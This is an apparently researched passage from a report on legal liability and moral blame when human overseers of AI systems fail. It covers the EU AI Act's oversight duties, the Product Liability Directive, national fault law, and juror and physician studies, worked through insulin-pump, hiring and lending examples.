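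For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two figures. A software firm with a turnover of €10 million would therefore pay at most €300,000 for selling a CV-sorting tool without an override function. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €30 million for not letting its recruiters use the override function. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital may be treated more leniently than a private one.

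The penalties in Article 99 apply to "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. An employed doctor or recruiter who oversees a system is not an operator, so an authority cannot fine them under that article, but a self-employed doctor who deploys a diagnostic system is an operator.

An authority can impose a fine even if nobody was harmed, because a missing stop function is itself a breach of the Act. When setting the amount, the authority has to consider how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered, whether the company was negligent and what precautions it had taken. A hospital that regularly tested its stop procedure should therefore pay less than one that never did.

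Fines may deter careless oversight, but they do not help a patient pay for care. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, objects that fines can punish a violation without compensating the victim, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is the EU's main law on compensation for defective products. It makes manufacturers liable for damage their defective products cause, even if they took every reasonable care. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly covers software.

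The new rules cover products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the old directive, even if they injure someone years later. The original text of the new rules said "after 9 December", but the old directive continues only for products from before that date, so a product first sold on 9 December would have fallen under neither. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

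A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, sells it under their own name or makes it for their own use. Under the preamble, developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers (DataGuidance, *EU*, 2024). The provider of a high-risk system will therefore usually be one. A hospital that buys a system and uses it as supplied is not a manufacturer, but it can become one if it substantially modifies the system without the manufacturer's consent and then puts it into service.

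Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- the loss or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

The manufacturer must also pay for financial losses that result from such damage, like the wages a patient loses after an injury. It does not have to pay for pure economic loss, where someone loses money without suffering any of the listed damage, for example through a refused loan or a missed job offer. Discrimination is not on the list either, so it does not support a claim by itself.

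According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault under the Directive if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. Many of the systems in Annex III, including those for hiring, exams and credit, mostly cause losses that the Directive does not cover. The Directive is much more useful to someone injured by a medical device.

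### Proving that a system was defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, the safety rules that apply and how people could reasonably be expected to use the product.

One wrong output does not necessarily make an AI system defective, since even a good diagnostic system is sometimes wrong. A manufacturer could argue that its system only makes proposals and is safe as long as a doctor checks them. This argument is weaker if the screen hides what the doctor needs to know, or if the manufacturer should have expected doctors to approve most proposals without much thought. Over-reliance is arguably a foreseeable use of any system that gives recommendations, since the AI Act expressly requires providers to address automation bias.

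The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be very difficult for a patient who has never seen the software, so the Directive requires the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds if the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also order the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.

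Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the patient shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. For especially complex products, a patient who finds it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causal link only has to show that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

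The duty to disclose applies to the defendant. A patient who sues only the manufacturer of an insulin pump cannot use that duty to obtain the hospital's record of what the doctor saw and did. The patient would have to get that record under national procedural law or by asking the hospital for the patient's own personal data.

### Can a breach of Article 14 count before it applies?

Article 14 of the AI Act starts to apply to Annex III systems almost a year after the Directive takes effect, and to medical devices almost 20 months after. This raises the question of whether a patient injured in 2027 by a pump without a working stop function could rely on Article 14 to have the court presume a defect.

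Before Article 14's date of application, a court would probably not accept it as a mandatory safety rule under the Directive, though none has ruled on the question. The Directive requires the rule to be both mandatory and "laid down" in EU law. The patient could argue that Article 14 has been "laid down" since it entered into force in August 2024, but no provider has to comply with it until it applies.

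Article 14 could still play a smaller part. Article 7 of the Directive requires a court assessing whether a product is defective to consider "relevant product safety requirements", and it does not say that these must be mandatory. A court might therefore accept Article 14 as evidence of the safety people can expect from a new system. The manufacturer could argue with good reason that lawmakers deliberately gave it more time to comply.

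The patient also has better options in 2027. Medical device law already sets mandatory safety requirements, and breaching one could trigger the presumption. If a pump keeps delivering insulin after a doctor has pressed stop, that may also count as an obvious malfunction.

Some Annex III systems that are on the market before December 2027 will never come under Article 14, so the people they injure cannot rely on this presumption. Suppose one of these systems ranks emergency calls for private ambulance companies, and a caller dies because it ranked the call too low. The caller's family would have to prove more than if a newer system had made the same mistake.

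Even when Article 14 applies, the family would have to show that the provider breached it. This would be difficult if the provider had followed a harmonised standard or could argue that the missing control would have been disproportionate.

### When the overseer's mistake contributed

Under Article 13 of the Directive, if a defective product and another person's act or omission together cause damage, the manufacturer remains liable for all of it. A provider therefore owes the patient the same amount even if the doctor should have caught the error. The provider may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards under national law.

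Without this rule, a provider could use human oversight to avoid liability, for example by adding an "approve" button to a dangerous system and blaming whoever pressed it. Article 15 of the Directive also prevents the provider from limiting or excluding its liability to the injured person by contract.

The rule applies only if the product was defective, so a provider whose system worked properly does not have to pay for a doctor's mistake. A court can also reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. For example, a patient at home who ignores a pump's alarms for hours may receive less. But a doctor's failure to respond to the alarms does not reduce a hospital patient's compensation.

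### Which countries are ready?

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from that summer by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and seven had taken early steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

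Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria seems certain to be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had not yet introduced a bill in parliament five days before the deadline.

Until a country that has missed the Directive's deadline passes its law, a patient there can sue a private manufacturer only under the existing national rules. Courts must interpret those rules in line with the Directive as far as possible, but they cannot rewrite a statute that contradicts it.

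The national laws will also differ somewhat, although the Directive is meant to set the same level of protection everywhere. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals make it easier for claimants to qualify for help with complex products. Finland also doesn't let manufacturers defend themselves by arguing that the defect was undiscoverable given the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter for AI systems, whose failures sometimes come to light only after long use.

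### Fault and employers' liability

The Directive leaves other national claims intact, and a patient who wants to sue a hospital for poor oversight will usually have to rely on one of them. Under the general rules of most member states, the patient must prove that someone acted negligently or intentionally and that this caused the damage. Negligence usually means failing to do what a reasonable person in the same position would have done. For a doctor, the standard is what a competent colleague would have done.

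If a competent doctor would have noticed that a dose was far too high, approving it was negligent, whether the doctor who did so trusted the machine too much, was tired or was distracted. The patient therefore does not have to prove automation bias, which makes negligence easier to prove than a provider's failure to make overseers aware of that bias.

A breach of the AI Act may help establish fault. In Germany, for example, someone who breaches a law meant to protect others can be liable for the resulting damage. It is not yet clear whether German courts will treat Articles 14 and 26 as such laws. Even if they do, a hospital that assigned an untrained overseer would be liable only if the lack of training contributed to an injury.

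A victim is usually more likely to sue the overseer's employer than the overseer, because the employer has more money and often has insurance. In France, employers are generally liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, and an employee who acted within the limits of their task usually does not have to pay the victim. In Germany, an employer can avoid this kind of liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, but that defence does not protect a hospital against a patient who has a treatment contract with it.

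Employers may also be liable for their own mistakes. If one doctor has to watch 60 pumps at night, the hospital may be negligent even if the doctor did everything possible.

If the employer pays damages, it may try to recover the money from the overseer. German labour courts limit how much it can recover according to how careless the employee was. An employee normally pays nothing after slight negligence, part of the damage after ordinary negligence, and most or all of it after gross negligence. Self-employed contractors hired to supervise software do not normally have this protection.

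### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed a second directive to help people bring fault-based claims over AI systems. It would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, even before the injured person sued. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gave AI recruitment services as an example of where this would help.

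Article 4 would also have made it easier to prove causation. The court would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's output if the defendant had breached a duty directly intended to prevent the damage, the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and the claimant had proved that the output led to the damage.

The original text, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, covered users who failed to monitor a high-risk system as its instructions required, or to suspend it where appropriate. An updated 2024 version, published by the Council of the EU, calls these users deployers and adds a reference to their monitoring and suspension duties under Article 26(5) of the AI Act. Both versions also covered providers whose systems did not allow the effective oversight that Article 14 requires.

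The presumption would have worked well for a failure to stop a system. If a hospital ignored warnings and left a faulty pump running, the later doses would be outputs that a timely suspension would have prevented, so a court could have presumed that the hospital's fault led to them.

It would have done little for a patient whose doctor approved an AI system's wrong proposal, because the doctor's mistake came after the output and could not have influenced it. The preamble also excluded damage that followed from a human assessment if the AI system had only provided information or advice. The reasoning was that such cases are no harder to prove than cases without AI, because a person's decision comes between the output and the damage.

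That point is fair about causation, since nobody doubts that the doctor's approval released the dose, but it is less convincing about fault. To show that the doctor was careless, the patient may need to know what the screen displayed, how certain the system's output appeared and how often the doctor had seen similar errors.

The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* finds no successor to it. Soares reports that in a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the member states' reluctance and argued that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

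Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members want new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, considers the AI Act sufficient. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison fits physical injuries, which the Product Liability Directive already covers, better than it fits lost jobs and loans.

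National courts must now decide when a deployer has to hand over its records, whether a breach of the AI Act counts as fault, and how much proof of causation to require. According to the preamble to the withdrawn directive, different national answers would fragment the law. A patient whose hospital failed to stop a pump may receive compensation in one country but not in another.

### One insulin pump, five outcomes

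Suppose a hospital buys a new smart insulin pump in 2029, when Article 14 and the Product Liability Directive both apply. Before each meal, the pump proposes a dose, which a doctor must confirm or change. Between meals, it adjusts the background rate by itself, and the doctor can stop these adjustments. One patient needs 4 units of insulin with lunch, and 14 units would seriously injure them.

| What the doctor does | Likely defendant | Legal basis | What the patient has to prove |
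|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms a wrong proposal of 14 units | Manufacturer and hospital | Product liability; fault or contract | A defect that led to the dose; that a competent doctor would have rejected it |
| Changes a wrong proposal of 14 units to 4 | Nobody | None, as there is no damage | – |
| Changes a correct proposal of 4 units to 14 | Hospital | Fault or contract | That a competent doctor would not have given 14 units |
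| Fails to stop a malfunction | Manufacturer and hospital | Product liability; fault or contract | An obvious malfunction; that a prompt stop would have prevented the injury |
| Presses stop, but nothing happens | Manufacturer | Product liability | A breach of Article 14 or an obvious malfunction |

**Following a wrong proposal.** The patient has a strong claim against the manufacturer if the software misread a blood value, because that would probably be a defect. The claim is less certain if the pump made a rare error that even a well-designed system could make. In either case, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the doctor. The hospital is also likely to be liable if the patient had never needed more than 6 units and the screen showed this. Even if the pump had always been reliable, that would hardly excuse a dose more than twice the patient's previous maximum.

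**Overriding a wrong proposal.** The patient is unharmed and has no claim, even though the pump was dangerous. But if the hospital keeps using the pump without investigating and another doctor approves the same error the next day, the record of the override will help the second patient prove that the hospital knew about the problem.

The first patient could have a claim if the doctor recognised the error but reduced the dose only to 9 units, which was still harmful. The manufacturer would argue that the doctor chose that dose. The patient would have to show that the wrong proposal contributed to the choice, for example because the doctor used 14 units as a starting point. The claim against the hospital would be simpler.

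**Overriding a correct proposal.** The manufacturer is probably not liable, because the pump was right. The patient might still argue that the pump should have warned the doctor about such a large dose, since a warning would still have left the doctor free to override. The pump's correct proposal is useful evidence against the hospital but does not prove negligence. The doctor may have had a good reason to depart from it, such as being told that the patient was about to eat a much larger meal. The court has to judge the decision by what the doctor could have known at the time.

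These outcomes may give hospitals a reason to discourage overrides. The manufacturer may have to pay some or all of the compensation if a doctor follows a wrong proposal, but the hospital will probably pay all of it if a doctor overrides a correct one. A hospital that considers only its legal costs could therefore prefer that doctors follow the pump, even if overrides prevent more injuries than they cause.

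**Failing to stop a malfunction.** A software fault makes an insulin pump deliver an extra unit every five minutes. An alarm sounds, but the doctor takes 40 minutes to respond. In a claim against the manufacturer, the patient can probably rely on the presumption that an obviously malfunctioning product is defective. The doctor's delay does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

The claim against the hospital depends on timing. Suppose a competent doctor would have stopped the pump within 15 minutes, after three extra units, and the patient could tolerate five. A prompt stop would have prevented the injury, so the delay caused it. If the patient could tolerate only one extra unit, the harm would have begun after ten minutes, before a prompt doctor could have stopped the pump. The hospital might then be liable only for any additional harm caused by the delay.

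**Having no working control.** This time the doctor presses stop at once, but the pump continues. The patient can argue that the pump breached Article 14(4)(e), which will be mandatory by 2029 and is meant to protect health. If the court agrees, it must presume a defect. The manufacturer might claim that the stop function worked when it sold the pump and failed later. It cannot use that defence if the failure came from software still under its control, including from a missing safety update.

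The doctor did nothing wrong, but the hospital could be liable if it knew from a test that the stop function did not work, if its own network blocked the command, or if it never taught staff how to disconnect the pump by hand. If the button works but hospital policy forbids doctors to press it without a manager's permission, the pump is not defective for lack of a stop function, and the patient's main claim is against the hospital.

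### A wrongly rejected job applicant

Suppose the supermarket chain's CV-sorting tool misreads a well-qualified applicant's two-column CV and places it among the 480 that the recruiter never sees. The applicant loses a chance at a job paying €30,000 a year.

The Product Liability Directive does not cover this loss. It does list medically recognised mental illness as a kind of damage, but an applicant who developed one would still have to prove that the tool was unsafe and that it caused the illness, which would be difficult after a single rejection.

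A fault-based claim against the software firm also faces obstacles. The applicant has no contract with the firm, and many national laws compensate pure economic loss only in special circumstances. The supermarket chain might recover its own losses under its contract with the firm, but that money would not go to the applicant.

Data protection law offers the applicant a better route to compensation from the chain. If nobody reviewed the rejection, it may have been an unlawful automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for financial and other damage caused by an infringement. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an infringement alone is not enough, so the applicant must also prove damage and show that the infringement caused it.

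Causation is hard to prove because the applicant might not have got the job anyway. If the tool had read the CV correctly and put the applicant on a shortlist of 20, the chance of being hired might have been about one in 20, worth €1,500 of a €30,000 annual salary. French courts can compensate people for losing a chance, but German courts generally require proof that the applicant would have been hired, so an applicant in Germany might receive nothing for the lost salary.

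The applicant's position is much stronger if the tool discriminated. Suppose it scored the CV low because of a two-year career break, and more women than men take such breaks. A rejected woman can bring a claim under EU equal-treatment law. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the chain has to prove that it did not discriminate, for example by showing that the criterion was necessary for the job. She does not have to prove that the recruiter or anyone else was at fault.

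The chain's liability also depends little on whether the recruiter followed the tool or overrode it. The chain is liable if the recruiter accepts a biased ranking or removes a woman whom a fair tool ranked first. The recruiter's role matters mainly as evidence. A record of overriding the tool only for women would help the applicant, while a record of careful, consistent reasons would help the chain.

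Compensation can still be small. If the applicant would have been rejected anyway, German law limits compensation for the discrimination itself to three months' pay, which is €7,500 at this salary. If the chain had given its recruiters no way to review the excluded applications, an authority could fine it up to €30 million, but the applicant would receive none of that money.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped the applicant obtain evidence about the tool from both companies. It would not have created a right to compensation for the lost job, because it left national law to determine which losses can be compensated. An applicant whose CV the tool misread without discrimination would still have had trouble winning damages in court.

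## When is it fair to blame the overseer?

When an AI system harms someone, courts usually make a company pay rather than its employee, but people may still blame the overseer. A hospital can discipline the doctor who approved a wrong dose, and a newspaper can name the doctor. Whether the blame is fair depends largely on what the overseer could have known and done at the time.

### The moral crumple zone

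A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when the system fails, despite having had only limited control. This protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose repair set off the accident.

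Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects to blaming them while overlooking the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. A moral crumple zone can therefore exist even if the overseer made a real mistake.

The AI Act will create many jobs in which an overseer could be blamed for a mistake that someone else's decision made more likely. Suppose a bank gives its loan officers three minutes per file, and one of them approves an AI system's discriminatory refusal. The bank will have a record of who clicked "confirm", but it may not have a record of who set the time limit.

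### Can oversight rules excuse a flawed system?

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes a related criticism of lawmakers. After reviewing 41 policy documents, Green argues that rules which assume oversight is effective create a false sense of security about adopting algorithms and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm that follows.

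Green gives several American examples. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania defended a tool that predicts child neglect and abuse, in part by pointing out that staff could depart from its results. The developer of COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, acknowledged that the tool can make mistakes and said that staff should override it where appropriate. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give them.

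In each case, people's freedom to override the tool served as an answer to criticism of it, whether or not they used that freedom well. Green cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County staff overrode many of the tool's errors, but considers most of the evidence from other settings discouraging.

This charge applies less to the AI Act than to a law that relies on oversight alone, because high-risk systems must also meet requirements for data quality, accuracy and other matters. But the charge would apply if authorities accepted a stop button and a training certificate as proof of effective oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the alternative that Green's criticism prompted, which is to require evidence that people can oversee a system before making them do so.

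### The case for a named person

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) sets out the case for having a human overseer. An AI system cannot compensate anyone, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter it. Putting a person in charge means someone can be asked to justify a decision and held responsible for it.

A person can also notice circumstances that the system doesn't take into account. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that the student has a learning disability. The teacher can then offer more time or a different kind of exam, while a system that applied the same standard to everyone would record another fail.

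However, Corrêa and colleagues think the Act only partly secures these benefits. It leaves most decisions about oversight measures to the provider, who may know little about the workplace, and it doesn't expressly guarantee overseers enough time. They worry that too much of the burden will fall on overseers, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". They think deployers' freedom to organise oversight also obliges them to define and test the overseer's tasks.

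The argument about individual circumstances is a good reason to give overseers real power, since a teacher who cannot change a mark can do little with what the student says. The argument about accountability is a reason to make someone answerable, but not necessarily the overseer. A bank could make its head of lending answerable, since that person sets the targets and can change them. If it makes only the loan officer answerable, it creates the situation Elish describes.

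### Knowledge and control

Sterz and colleagues note that most theories of moral responsibility require a causal connection to the outcome, sufficient knowledge and a degree of autonomy. The researchers turn these into three conditions for an overseer: causal power, "epistemic access" (knowing enough about the situation) and self-control. An overseer who meets all three is morally responsible. To be effective, the overseer must also want to reduce the risk.

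The AI Act supports most of these conditions, but a loan officer could still fail to meet any of them:

| Condition | Support in the AI Act | How a loan officer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Override and stop powers; the deployer's duty to give authority | A manager reverses every override |
| Knowledge | Understanding the system and its output; training | The screen hides whose debt lowered the score |
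| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias; necessary support | Nobody could stay alert through 300 similar files |
| Intention to reduce risk | Nothing explicit | The officer only wants to meet the target |

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores what the overseer does. An overseer with only pseudo-options lacks causal power, regardless of the job description. So blaming an overseer isn't necessarily fair just because a bank has appointed one.

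An overseer can lack knowledge even when their power to override a system is real. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) discusses a thought experiment by Baum and colleagues about Herbert, a personnel executive. Herbert rejects an applicant called April on the recommendation of a hiring system that is biased against Black women. The system gives no reasons, but it is accredited, and Herbert justifiably believes it is fair.

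According to Baum and colleagues, Herbert does not deserve blame for the discrimination because he was not in a position to know about it. Kozlovski adds that Herbert cannot properly answer for it either, because he can explain why he trusted the system but not why it rejected April.

Herbert can still be asked why he relied on the recommendation without reading April's application. His excuse that he could not have known would be much harder to accept if he had watched the system reject one qualified Black woman after another.

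### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) responds to the debate about autonomous weapons with a theory intended to apply more widely. The theory covers the whole arrangement of people and machines, and sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. One example of a system that fails this requirement is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A CV-sorting tool fails in the same way if it marks applicants down for a two-column layout, because layout has nothing to do with whether someone can do the job.

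**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. For example, the provider's engineers might know that a hiring tool misreads some CVs but assume checking is the recruiter's job. The recruiter might accept that job but believe the tool reads every CV correctly. Nobody then meets the condition, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

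Tracing can also lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, a doctor who skipped the training on an insulin pump may be to blame for an error that the training would have taught them to recognise. If the hospital offered no training, the responsibility lies with the hospital.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make such checks possible. A doctor should therefore find out how to stop a pump before the night shift begins. But a junior doctor who has to watch 60 pumps may be able only to report that the task is impossible, not to refuse it. If the hospital ignores the report, it should bear most of the blame for a missed alarm.

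### When the overseer disagrees with the employer

Suppose a supermarket chain decides to reject anyone who has taken a career break of more than a year, and sets up its CV-sorting tool accordingly. A recruiter finds that the tool has excluded a well-qualified woman who spent two years caring for a sick child. The recruiter thinks the policy discriminates against women and puts her on the shortlist anyway.

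The tool responds perfectly to the chain's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should track, and accept that a system can serve bad goals while under meaningful human control. The chain's control over the tool therefore doesn't settle whether the recruiter was right.

Kozlovski describes three proposals for deciding which reasons count:

- Veluwenkamp would have systems track good reasons, rather than whatever reasons happen to motivate people.
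- Siebert and colleagues would set moral boundaries in advance for what a system should consider.
- Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would rank reasons by how close they are to the immediate action. A system may act on a closer reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one. For example, a driver's wish to steer a self-driving car gives way to the general aim of safety.

In the hiring case, the recruiter's wish to help this applicant is the closest reason, the chain's policy is more distant, and the law on equal treatment is the most distant. Sympathy alone would not justify going against the policy, but the law takes precedence over the policy. If the policy is discriminatory, the applicant's right to equal treatment justifies the override.

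The AI Act supports this result, since one purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights. An employer who appoints someone for that purpose cannot fairly call them disloyal for protecting an applicant's rights. But this argument applies only when rights are at stake. If the recruiter simply thinks the chain overvalues shop experience, the chain's view should prevail, because the chain is entitled to decide what kind of staff it wants.

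The recruiter may not know whether the policy is unlawful, since the chain might be able to justify it for a job that requires up-to-date knowledge. The recruiter could also be prejudiced or mistaken about what is fair. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment tended to favour applicants of their own nationality, and such a preference can feel like fairness to the person who has it.

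A sensible compromise is to let the recruiter keep the applicant in the process while someone independent of the hiring manager reviews the policy. If the recruiter is wrong, the chain loses an hour on an interview, which is less serious than an applicant losing the chance of a job because a recruiter who was right had to follow the policy.

Sometimes the reasons don't settle which choice is right. Two applicants for the last interview place may have such different strengths that neither is better, yet they are not exactly equal. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and argues that none of the three proposals deals with it adequately. It is then fair to ask the recruiter to explain the choice, but not to blame them for not choosing the right applicant when there wasn't one.

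### How people judge someone who disagrees with an AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how potential jurors would judge a radiologist who missed something on a scan. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented lawsuits, one of them over missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and, if so, whether the AI had found the problem.

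In every version of the case, the radiologist missed the same bleeding and the patient suffered the same harm. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleeding. The share rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed.

Information about the AI's errors made participants more lenient. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced support for the patient from half to a third.

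People's judgments also depended on how the radiologist worked. In a follow-up experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who wrongly rejected an AI's correct warning. 74.7% sided with the patient if the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% if the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it. AJMC (2026), a trade publication, notes that it is not known whether reading the scan twice would also help when the AI misses the problem.

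An independent first reading is some evidence of care, so people can reasonably consider it when assigning blame. But it may protect the doctor from blame more than it protects the patient. In the trial by Everett and colleagues described earlier, clinicians who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's did not score higher overall.

These were American mock jurors, while many European courts rely on professional judges and experts. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) therefore included 248 German physicians, 1,202 American adults and 1,358 German adults. Everyone read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale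 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

Rejecting advice to give the standard dose means giving a nonstandard one, so a low rating could reflect the treatment rather than the disagreement with the AI. Arranging the results by the dose the patient received separates the two:

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
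|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

For the same dose, every group gave doctors lower ratings when the AI had disagreed. Among German physicians, the difference was statistically significant only for the nonstandard dose, where it was about three-quarters of a point. Even the lowest rating in the table is above the scale's midpoint, so participants on average leaned towards calling the decision reasonable.

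The physicians came from university hospitals and may have less forensic experience than court-appointed experts, and one invented cancer case cannot represent all of medicine. The American result seems fairly stable, since *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found the same with 2,000 adults. But in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Bernstein warns that perceptions of AI are changing quickly.

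There is also evidence that people hold an overseer less responsible when the overseer has less control. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, asked 300 adults about an AI-assisted legal decision that had turned out badly. Participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 when the AI had only searched documents. The rating fell to 4.44 when the AI had made a recommendation that the reviewer could revise, and to 3.87 when the reviewer had mainly checked for obvious procedural errors.

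This is partly reassuring about moral crumple zones, but the participants knew exactly how little the reviewer had done, which the public often doesn't know after a real accident. Participants also assigned more responsibility to the AI as its role grew, from 1.99 to 4.76. Liu and Li measured only the responsibility assigned to the reviewer and the AI, so the results do not show whether people would have blamed the organisation that gave the reviewer such a small role.

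### Does fear of blame make overseers defer?

Many radiologists fear being blamed. The review *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast imaging specialists named lawsuits as a source of stress. In a European survey, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for harm caused by an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

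The brain-scan figures show how this fear could lead a doctor to defer. Suppose a doctor who makes a mistake has a 75% chance of losing in court after disagreeing with the AI, and a 50% chance after agreeing with it. If *p* is the probability that the AI is wrong, the risk of losing is

- 75% × (1 − *p*) for a doctor who overrides, and
- 50% × *p* for a doctor who defers.

The two are equal when *p* is 60%, so a doctor who cared only about lawsuits would follow the AI even when 55% sure that it was wrong. This assumes that jurors would treat every kind of mistake like a missed bleed, which Bernstein and colleagues did not test. Jurors might react differently to a doctor who follows a false alarm and orders unnecessary treatment.

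Fear of blame can also encourage overrides if one kind of mistake is easier to see than the other. Green reports that American judges often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant. They may fear being blamed if a released defendant commits a crime, whereas nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Green's evidence doesn't establish that this is their motive.

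A loan officer is in a similar position, because the bank finds out about unpaid loans but not about wrong refusals. An officer who fears blame therefore has a reason to override the tool when it recommends approval and to follow it when it recommends refusal. Both choices protect the officer but leave the applicant without a loan.

None of these experiments measured whether fear of blame changed how overseers behaved. A bank could look for this effect by comparing overrides of approvals with overrides of refusals and having other staff reassess a sample of both. It could also reduce the incentive by judging officers on whether they examined the evidence and gave sound reasons, including when they agreed with the tool.
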